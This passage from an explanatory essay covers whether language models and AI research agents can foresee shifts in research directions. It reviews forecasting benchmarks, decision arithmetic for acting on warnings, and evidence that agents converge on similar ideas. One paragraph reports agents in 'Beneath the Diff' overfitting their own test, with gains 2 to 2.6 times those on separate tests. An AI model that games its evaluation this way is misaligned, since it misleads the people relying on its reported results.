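| Extend each topic's past trend in a straight line | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Add up the citations of the topic's past papers | 0.61 | −2.37 |
| Add up the h-indices of the topic's authors | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Citations best predicted which topics would gain relative to others, but forecasts based on them were far off in size. The methods with a positive R² explained only about a sixth of the variation between topics.

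Ajith and colleagues tried only simple formulas on this task, not language models, so their results are a baseline for later methods. Extending a straight line assumes that the future will resemble the recent past, so its modest success is better evidence of how much of a year's change continues an existing trend than of anyone's ability to foresee a change in direction.

### Describing research before it appears

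In IdeaForecastBench, Li and colleagues have models propose research ideas instead of choosing between two that someone has already written. A model receives the papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics up to a monthly cutoff and proposes five ideas. With 12 cutoffs from July 2024 to June 2025, this makes 624 episodes. The targets are the papers that appear between the cutoff and the end of the third month after it.

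For each idea, a program retrieves the ten most similar later papers, and a second language model scores how closely each paper matches the idea's problem, method and specifics, rating each of the three separately from 0 to 3. An idea counts as realized if the problem and method scores total at least 5 and the specifics score is at least 2.

Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, had at least one realized idea in 95.4% of episodes when given a summary of recent papers, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4.1. With recent abstracts instead of a summary, the rates were 61.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 48.7% for GPT-4.1.

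A figure of 95% doesn't establish near-perfect foresight, because vague ideas are easier to match. Another model, which didn't see the later papers, rated how broad the ideas were on a scale from 0 to 12. Qwen2.5-14B's ideas averaged 6.48 and GPT-4.1's averaged 3.58. The broadest group of forecasts matched a later paper 40.6% of the time, and the narrowest 20.5%. Qwen2.5-14B kept its lead when Li and colleagues tried a stricter matching rule. But a broad idea can also match a paper closely, so they leave open how much of the lead comes from foresight.

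There are other reasons for caution. An episode has 313 later papers on average that an idea could match, and an idea that continues existing work counts as a success. Li and colleagues did not include a baseline that repeats the ideas of last month's papers, which might do well. People also find the matching hard. Eight annotators who judged idea–paper pairs in an earlier version of the experiment agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.135).

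Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the four models tested, is the most likely to have been trained on the target papers, yet it scored lowest, at 53.2% when given the summary. Memorization therefore does not seem to explain the results.

#### Hints from the future

A test can also give away part of the answer. In another task from Ajith and colleagues, a model receives the works that most influenced a later paper and writes that paper's title and abstract. A judge model rates the similarity to the real abstract from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and 5.86 when it could search the earlier literature. An abstract picked at random from the influential works scored 4.31. The list of works is a hint, because it did not exist until the researchers had chosen what to build on.

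Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models on papers from 2024 conferences and tested them on papers from 2025. They gave each model a research question from a 2025 paper, along with some earlier works that the paper cites, and scored the model's proposal by how closely it matched the most similar 2025 paper. Training raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 63.0 to 69.7.

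Without training, the model scored 62.6 when it had only the question and 51.3 when it had only the earlier works. Most of the help therefore came from the question, even though Wang and colleagues had removed the paper's key ideas from it. A funder in 2024 would have had to think of the question too. Expert readers rated the trained model's proposals about as highly as proposals derived from published papers, with 25 wins, 25 losses and 10 ties. This is better evidence that the model wrote good proposals than that it foresaw research, since both sets of proposals started from the same question.

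Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, found a way to measure how much help a model receives. The model asks multiple-choice questions about an unseen paper and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which knows the paper, picks the right answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability p, it pays

cost = −log₂ p bits

An answer with a probability of one half counts as 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 8 counts as 3 bits. The questions continue until the model describes the paper's central idea well enough to satisfy a judge. Wen, Ma and Liang prove that a model needing K bits on average would produce the idea without help with a probability of at least 2^(−K). In their example, three answers totaling 7.38 bits lead to a well-known design for image networks, so the model would reach it without help with a probability of at least about 1 in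 170.

Researchers tested five models on 87 papers from May to September 2026, each the most popular paper of its day on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The best single model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits. Choosing at random among Fable 5.1, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lowered the median to 55.8 bits, which guarantees a probability of only about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁶.

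That number is a lower bound, and Wen, Ma and Liang caution that a model can have good ideas without being likely to have a particular one. A human expert trying to guess the central idea of one specific future paper would presumably also fail almost every time. The bit counts show roughly where the difficulty lies. If all the options were equally likely, the opening questions, which locate the paper in a tree of 3,035 topics and then among 11 kinds of contribution, would take about 15 bits. Most of the remaining 55 would go to specifying the idea within its topic.

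To guard against leakage, the researchers excluded papers whose titles the models seemed to remember. A model could still know an idea without remembering the paper's title, so the researchers may have underestimated how hard some ideas were to anticipate.

#### Many proposals, few shared methods

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let models write many proposals instead of five, since a research community also tries many things. They froze the literature in four areas at the end of 2025, had six models write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers from January to August 2026. A program breaks each document into its contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gives more weight to matches that are rare among human papers.

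The models' proposals reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on which earlier papers they cited, where the human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another. This standard is demanding for a forecaster because someone writing in August 2026 could draw on results from that January. Still, no group of proposals reached half the human level, and the scores of even groups up to 17 times larger levelled off well below it.

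Proposals matched the human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing their origin gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in none of the human papers. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weak ideas rather than directions people had overlooked. However, reviewers in 2010 might also have called deep networks a weak idea, so expert opinion is a poor test of the ideas that start shifts.

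Leakage does not seem to have raised the scores, since the models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than newer ones that could have seen the target papers. As in IdeaForecastBench, the older models may have matched more because their ideas were more general.

Simulated research also becomes more uniform. Ajith and colleagues had GPT-5 write a year of papers starting in October 2024, adding each day's papers to the literature it used the next day. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones, and they became steadily less novel relative to the growing literature. Most of that decline disappeared when they were compared only with literature from before October 2024, so GPT-5 was mainly repeating its own earlier papers. A simulation that repeats itself in this way is unlikely to produce a shift in research payoffs.

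### Whether the tests contain a shift

The table lists the dates and main results of these studies. The scores are not comparable between rows because the tasks and measures differ.

| Study | Information up to | Outcomes from | Best score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 2024 | 2025 | 83.1% correct | 71.7% untrained |
| Mule and colleagues, main test | Same years as outcomes | Same years as training | 77.1% correct | 61.1% for GPT-5 |
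| Ajith and colleagues, topics | September 2024 | October 2024 – September 2025 | R² of 0.17 | 0 for the average change |
| Li and colleagues | Monthly, July 2024 – June 2025 | The following months | 95.4% of episodes | 61.5% without a summary |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 2025 | 69.7 | 63.0 untrained |
| Zhong and colleagues, ideas | End of 2025 | January – August 2026 | 18% of human level, on average | 100% by definition |
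| Wen, Ma and Liang | Varies by model | May – September 2026 | 55.8 bits | 69.9 bits for the best single model |

The best candidate for a shift in these periods is the move towards spending more computation on each answer. The releases of o1 and R1 date this change to between September 2024 and January 2025, within or just before several of the test periods. It could be used to test foresight, but the main scores average over all topics and dates, so a judge could have missed this change completely and still scored well overall.

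A judge can score well overall and still do badly on the pairs that matter most for foreseeing a shift, which compare an idea from before the shift with one from after it. If these make up 5% of the pairs in a test, a judge that gets 80% of the other pairs right but only 20% of these would score 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20%, or 77%.

Researchers would have to deliberately collect more of those pairs to report accuracy on them separately. In a test of 904 pairs, 5% is about 45, and an accuracy of 50% on 45 pairs has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

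IdeaForecastBench comes closest to allowing a test of this kind because its forecast cutoffs move forward month by month. The first three fall before the o1 preview, so someone could check whether the ideas from July to September 2024 included spending more computation on answers, then compare them with the ideas from later cutoffs. GPT-4.1 would be a suitable model because its knowledge stops before the first cutoff.

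The shifts of 2012 and 2017 are harder to use as tests of foresight, because every current language model has learned from text in which deep networks and Transformers had already succeeded. A test would need a model trained only on text from before the shift in question, so that it had the same information as a person at the time. It would also show whether the model used the information it had, which is one of the conditions for forecasting a break.

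### Scrambling the dates

A judge that understands how research changes should take the dates of papers into account. Muntakim and colleagues tested this with their collection of labelled links between papers. They trained models to predict links using citing papers up to 2020, tuned them on 2021–22 and tested them on 2023–24. The score is the chance that a model ranks a real link above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

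Muntakim and colleagues then shuffled the publication years. If a model's score stays the same, it has learned from the content of the papers and not from the order in which they appeared. Their own model, SciTraj-Pair, scored 0.288 lower, a drop of more than half the difference between a perfect score and guessing. They conclude that its predictions depend on the order in which research develops.

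Part of the fall may simply come from how two of the six link types are defined. One requires the papers to be at most two years apart, and the other requires at least five years. Together they make up 22% of all links. A model can use the true years to recognize these links by subtraction, without understanding how a field develops. A fairer version of the test would leave out these two types.

Shuffling dates is a useful check on any judge of research ideas, because a judge that scores just as well with the dates scrambled cannot be adjusting for when an idea appeared. The model by Mule and colleagues could hardly adjust, because they removed years from the descriptions of ideas. Unless the wording gives clues to the date, the model has to give the same verdict when comparing deep networks with hand-designed features in 2005 as in 2012, although new hardware and larger data sets had changed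 which one would win.

A change in score shows only that the judge uses dates. It may use them badly, for instance by always rating the newer idea higher.

### When the human standard is unsteady

Many systems that rank ideas learn from human ratings, which may also change. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas in their own fields twice, usually a few weeks apart. Each round included six ideas written by a language model and one idea from a recent paper, which was the same in both rounds as a control. The researchers did not know that one idea would be repeated.

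The control's average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed. Individual ratings were much less stable. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating must change by about 4.4 points to clearly reflect a change of mind rather than ordinary inconsistency. The weight researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

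Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned their system to the first-round ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After subtracting the change in each person's rating of the control idea, the difference was −0.16. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement was temporary.

The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both no gain and a true gain of 0.29. Subtracting one noisy rating from each person's results also adds noise. There is much better evidence that individual ratings are unreliable than that standards moved in one direction.

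A few weeks is also too short for the payoffs in most fields to shift, so the study mainly measures noise that would be there even in a stable field. Averaging five independent ratings reduces the typical error from about 1.6 points to about 0.7. Averaging does not help if a whole community changes its mind together, as when researchers who had preferred hand-designed features switched to deep networks. Detecting such a change would require rating the same control ideas over several years.

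### A bet on the Transformer

Most of these studies test a forecaster on many small questions at once. The machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush instead bet publicly on one large question, whether a Transformer-like model would still hold the best results on most benchmark tasks in language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would and Rush that it would not. The bet has a set date and measure, unlike most predictions about research directions, and nobody could have known the answer when they made it in 2022.

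Someone with no view on the Transformer's merits could have started from its age. If something is observed at a random moment in its life and has lasted a years so far, the chance that it will last another b years is a/(a + b). In mid-2022 the Transformer was five years old and the deadline was four and a half years away, which gives 5/9.5, or about 53%. Chip makers were designing their products for Transformers, which was a reason to raise that estimate.

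As of October 2026, the Transformer is more than nine years old and the deadline is less than three months away. If a Transformer-like model still leads, the same formula gives it about a 97% chance of leading at the deadline. No model without attention appears to have taken the lead across language benchmarks, so Frankle is the clear favourite.

The phrase "Transformer-like" could still cause an argument. Several developers have built hybrids that keep attention in some layers and replace it in others with state space layers, which pass a running summary along the text much as recurrent networks did. In Jamba, a 2024 model from AI21 Labs, one layer in eight uses attention. If a model like Jamba led most benchmarks, Frankle could point out that it still relied on attention, and Rush could reply that most of its layers did not. The companies behind many of the strongest models also publish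 little about their designs, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a leading model counts as Transformer-like.

The bet also measures which architecture holds the records, but research effort may be more productive elsewhere. Transformers could keep every record because companies spend the most money on them, even while a team with a small budget gains more per project from working on hybrids. A student who chose a thesis topic in 2022 would have needed a forecast of where effort would be most productive, and the bet will not settle that whichever side wins.

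## What a warning is worth

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it and does better than they would by waiting, noticing the break in the first bad results, and correcting for it. In economic data, waiting and correcting is hard to beat.

### One missed period

Castle and colleagues compare the two in their simulation, where the variable z adds 4 to y in every period from period 95 on. Because y also keeps 80% of its previous value each period, its average rises from 0 to 4, 7.2, 9.76 and 11.81, and would eventually settle at 20. The table shows the average error of four forecasters.

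| | Period 95 | Period 96 | Period 97 | Period 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the date and strength of the effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the old model unchanged | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Copies the last result | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 | 2.05 |
| Uses intercept correction | 4 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The data from before the break don't show z's effect, so every feasible method misses by 4 in period 95. After that, the unchanged model keeps leaving out the 4 that z adds. Copying the last result was wrong only once when a payoff dropped from 10 to 4 and stayed there, but here y keeps rising, so the copied forecast stays one step behind. Intercept correction adds the missing 4 from period 96 on, and its typical error is then about 1.5, mostly noise, compared with 4.1 for the unchanged model.

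Compared with intercept correction, foresight saves a single miss of 4. Compared with never correcting, it saves 4 in every period.

Correcting for a small shift can make a forecast less accurate. Correction raises the variance of the noise from 1 to 2, while leaving a shift of size γ uncorrected adds γ² to the squared error. Correction therefore improves accuracy only if the shift is larger than the noise's standard deviation. When Castle and colleagues reduced the shift to 0.8, intercept correction was less accurate than leaving the model alone.

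### When results come late

In the simulation, the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. When a payoff fell from 10 to 4, a two-period delay tripled the loss. Here the same delay increases the loss even more, because y keeps rising. The forecaster misses by 4, 7.2 and 9.76 before the correction takes effect in period 98, so foresight prevents a loss of about 21, compared with 4 without the delay.

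Some automated research gets feedback almost as fast as the original simulation did. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce faults in small language models, such as flattering the user. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across ten faults, and each method took about 30 minutes of training. On two faults, most agents began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. About halfway through, they switched to preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, because that had begun to score higher, so they did not need to foresee which method would win.

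Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect this to become harder for faults that appear only when a model works on its own for days, since each test would then need many long runs. They suggest training a forecaster to predict whether a method will work, so that expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. Most research projects are similarly slow to test.

### Stay, move or try it first

Suppose that a researcher must choose a direction for the next project. Staying in the present direction pays 10, or 2 if a rival direction displaces it. Moving to the rival now pays 6 if nothing changes and 12 if the shift comes. With p as the probability of a shift, the expected payoffs are

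stay: 10 − 8p
move: 6 + 6p

They are equal at p = 4/14, or about 29%. The warning from topic counts has a precision of 27%, just below this, so the researcher should stay despite it.

The researcher could also run a small trial of the rival direction first. If the trial always shows whether the shift is coming but lowers the payoff by 0.5, the researcher ends up with 11.5 if the shift comes and 9.5 if it doesn't.

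| | No shift | Shift | Expected at 27% | Expected at 13.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 2 | 7.84 | 8.92 |
| Move | 6 | 12 | 7.62 | 6.81 |
| Try first | 9.5 | 11.5 | 10.04 | 9.77 |

At 27%, the trial gains 2.2 over staying, compared with 0.85 at the 13.5% base rate without a warning. The warning is too weak to justify moving, but it makes a trial more than twice as valuable.

This calculation uses 27%, the chance that a topic's paper count surges, as the chance of a shift in payoffs. It also assumes that the researcher cares only about the average payoff, knows all four payoffs in advance and cannot change direction partway through. Finally, it assumes that the trial is instant and never wrong, and that other people's choices do not affect the result.

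#### When the warning changes the choice

A trial that catches a shift raises the payoff from 2 to 12, and each trial subtracts 0.5, so a trial is worth running whenever the chance of a shift exceeds 5%. In the test of topic counts, even the unflagged topics surged 7% of the time. If each of the 223 topics is a separate decision, the best choice is therefore to try them all. This catches 30 surges, for a gain of 300, and the trials subtract 111.5, leaving a net gain of 188.5. Trying only the 71 flagged topics catches 19 surges, for a net gain of 154.5. When trials subtract this little, the flag changes no decision and is worth nothing.

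If a trial costs 1 instead, trying everything gains 77 and trying only the flagged topics gains 119. The warning is now worth 42, because it shows which topics to skip.

A warning also matters more when trials are unreliable. If a trial is right only 80% of the time, running it still beats staying by about 1.1 when the chance of a shift is 27%. When the chance is 13.5%, running it does slightly worse than staying, so only a researcher with a warning should run it.

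#### When switching late is good enough

The researcher may be able to stay, watch for bad results and switch halfway through the project. Suppose that the payoff builds up evenly and switching is free. If the shift becomes visible after a fraction f of the project, staying and then switching pays 12 − 10f after a shift, instead of 2. The trial is better only if

10 × f × p > 0.5

At 27%, f must be above about 19%, which is about seven months of a three-year thesis. A student who would notice the shift sooner does not need the trial. Without a warning, at 13.5%, the limit is about 13 months, so a student who would take a year to notice needs the trial only after a warning.

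### Warnings that change the outcome

If people act on a warning, they may prevent the event, as the driver with the repaired brakes did. Castle and colleagues also cite the economist Maurice Obstfeld on the opposite case, where expectations help to cause a currency crisis. Investors who expect a currency to fall sell it, and their selling can make it fall.

Both effects are plausible in research. If students and funders choose topics from Khanbayov and Kurban's list for 2028, some will surge partly because they were listed, which will make the method look better than it is.

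A warning can also lose its value by attracting so many people that little is left for each of them. If crowding halved the example's payoff of 12 for moving after a shift, the researcher would need a probability of 50% instead of 29% to justify moving without a trial. The trial's gain at a 27% probability would fall from 2.2 to about 0.6. People who stay behind may benefit from having fewer competitors.

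A forecaster could measure these effects by publishing a random half of the warnings and sealing the rest until the forecast period ends. If 27 of 100 sealed warnings came true and 40 of 100 published ones did, publication would have raised the rate by 13 percentage points. If only 10 of the published ones came true, readers had probably acted to prevent some of the events. A forecaster of banking crises could hardly justify keeping half the warnings secret, but sealing forecasts about research topics would do much less harm.

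### Many agents reading the same signals

Crowding may worsen as researchers rely on AI agents to choose their projects. In *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers use the same model, so their decisions and mistakes coincide. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) noted that nobody had directly tested whether this happens when agents carry out whole empirical studies. There is now more evidence on how agents choose ideas.

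The largest test is by Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They used five agent systems and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of 12 scientific fields. Each agent started from five related papers and was told to propose something new. They then measured how far apart the ideas were in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no measured difference.

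The agents' ideas were 0.554 apart on average, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between human papers from the same areas. Using different models did little to spread the ideas out, as ideas from two different models were still only 0.570 apart on average. The agents' ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did (0.322 against 0.410). Mathematics was the only field where the agents' ideas were not more concentrated than the human papers.

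Part of the gap may come from style, since the measure works on text and language models tend to write alike. The agents also covered 28.5% of the most frequent keywords in the next year's papers, against 36.5% for human papers that built on the same starting papers. But the human authors had an advantage because they wrote later and could see where the field was going.

People's ideas crowd together too. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) proposes judging a model against unaided people, with a coefficient that equals 1 when the model adds no crowding beyond theirs. If similarity is one minus distance, the 7.5% gap in Tang and Yang's distances becomes a similarity of 0.446 for agents and 0.401 for people, so the agents' ideas were about 11% more alike.

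#### Maps of crowded topics

Zhong and colleagues compared model proposals with the papers of 2026 and tested whether agents spread out when they know which directions are crowded. Some agents knew only their field. Others received a map of its most common tasks and methods, with the share of 2025 papers on each. A third group received one assigned topic per agent, and a fourth received a topic and could read the other agents' earlier proposals. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 4 Scout in the field of world models. A variety score of 100 would mean that no proposal shared its problem, approach or other main parts with similar proposals. The match score measures how much of the 2026 papers' content the proposals covered.

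| | Variety of ideas | Match with 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Field only | 35.3 | 2.7 |
| Map of crowded directions | 27.7 | 1.8 |
| Assigned topic | 61.4 | 4.4 |
| Assigned topic and others' proposals | 62.9 | 3.9 |
| Human papers | 84.3 | 13.9 |

The map made the ideas less varied. It did the same for Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in six of eight comparisons across the four fields. The agents may have treated the list of common topics as a list of suggestions. If so, a published warning that a topic is about to surge could also make ideas less varied.

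Assigning topics to agents nearly doubled the variety of their proposals, while letting them read one another's added little. The match still stayed far below the human level, so spreading agents across topics is not enough to give them foresight.

Agents can also converge on the same topics because those topics are easy to study. In experiments from *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people specified only a broad area, and the agents tended to choose questions with public data and well-documented resources. Changing one sentence of the instructions led the same model to study societal problems instead of computer caches. The sentence that sets the area may therefore affect the choice of question more than any signal the agent finds later.

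People who use AI tools seem to narrow their choices as well. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. AI use was also associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied. These are correlations, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in other ways.

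#### Does narrowing hurt?

The evidence on results is mixed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine agents in parallel on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Without assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few methods. When each began with a different direction, their methods stayed varied, and they improved faster and finished with a better score.

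Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no such benefit when they gave five agents different directions written by human researchers. Their agents also narrowed their search. On the flattery problem, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, an approach that dominates the literature. The breadth of the search did not correlate with the score. Crowding may have done little harm here because agents that get a result within hours can leave a crowded method soon after a better one appears. Both comparisons involve few runs, so the difference could also be chance.

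Fast feedback helps only if it measures the right thing. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, followed agents through 500 rounds of editing and testing a program that trains or prompts a language model. The agents kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%. By round 300, the gains on the agents' own test were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on separate tests. Such an agent quickly adjusts to a misleading target and cannot tell from its scores that it should look elsewhere.

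However, separate copies of an agent do not always choose the same approach. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming task. The runs settled into five approaches, and each run mostly kept refining its own. Their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, so the choice of approach made a large difference, and more computing time did not close the gap.

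Cai and colleagues then interrupted the runs at intervals to make four copies of the agent. Each copy kept the agent's files but not its conversation history. They let each copy work for a while, then continued with the best one. Across 13 tasks with the same total budget, this method scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.47 for a single uninterrupted run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs. Copying alone or erasing the history alone helped less. The copies work much like the small trial in the researcher's decision, except that they run on a schedule and need no warning.

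#### Keeping one group out of step

Crowding does the most harm when it makes everyone miss the same shift. The topic-count rule missed 37% of surges, so five groups relying on it would all miss a given surge 37% of the time. If each group instead used an independent rule of the same quality, all five would miss it only about 0.7% of the time. Real rules would fall in between because they draw on the same papers, and Tang and Yang's results suggest that changing the model does little to make them more independent.

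Near the threshold, a group that goes against the ranking gives up little expected payoff. Suppose ten groups face the stay-or-move decision with a 27% chance of a shift, and results become visible only when a project is at least half finished. If one group moves and the other nine stay throughout, the ten groups' combined expected payoff is only 0.22 lower than if all stay. But if the shift comes, the group that moved can report it halfway through, and the other nine can switch and earn 7 each instead of 2. That adds 5 × 27%, or 1.35, to the expected payoff of each of the nine, about 12 in total. The gain disappears if the nine would have noticed the shift in their own results by then, or if all ten take their advice from the same model and none of them moves.
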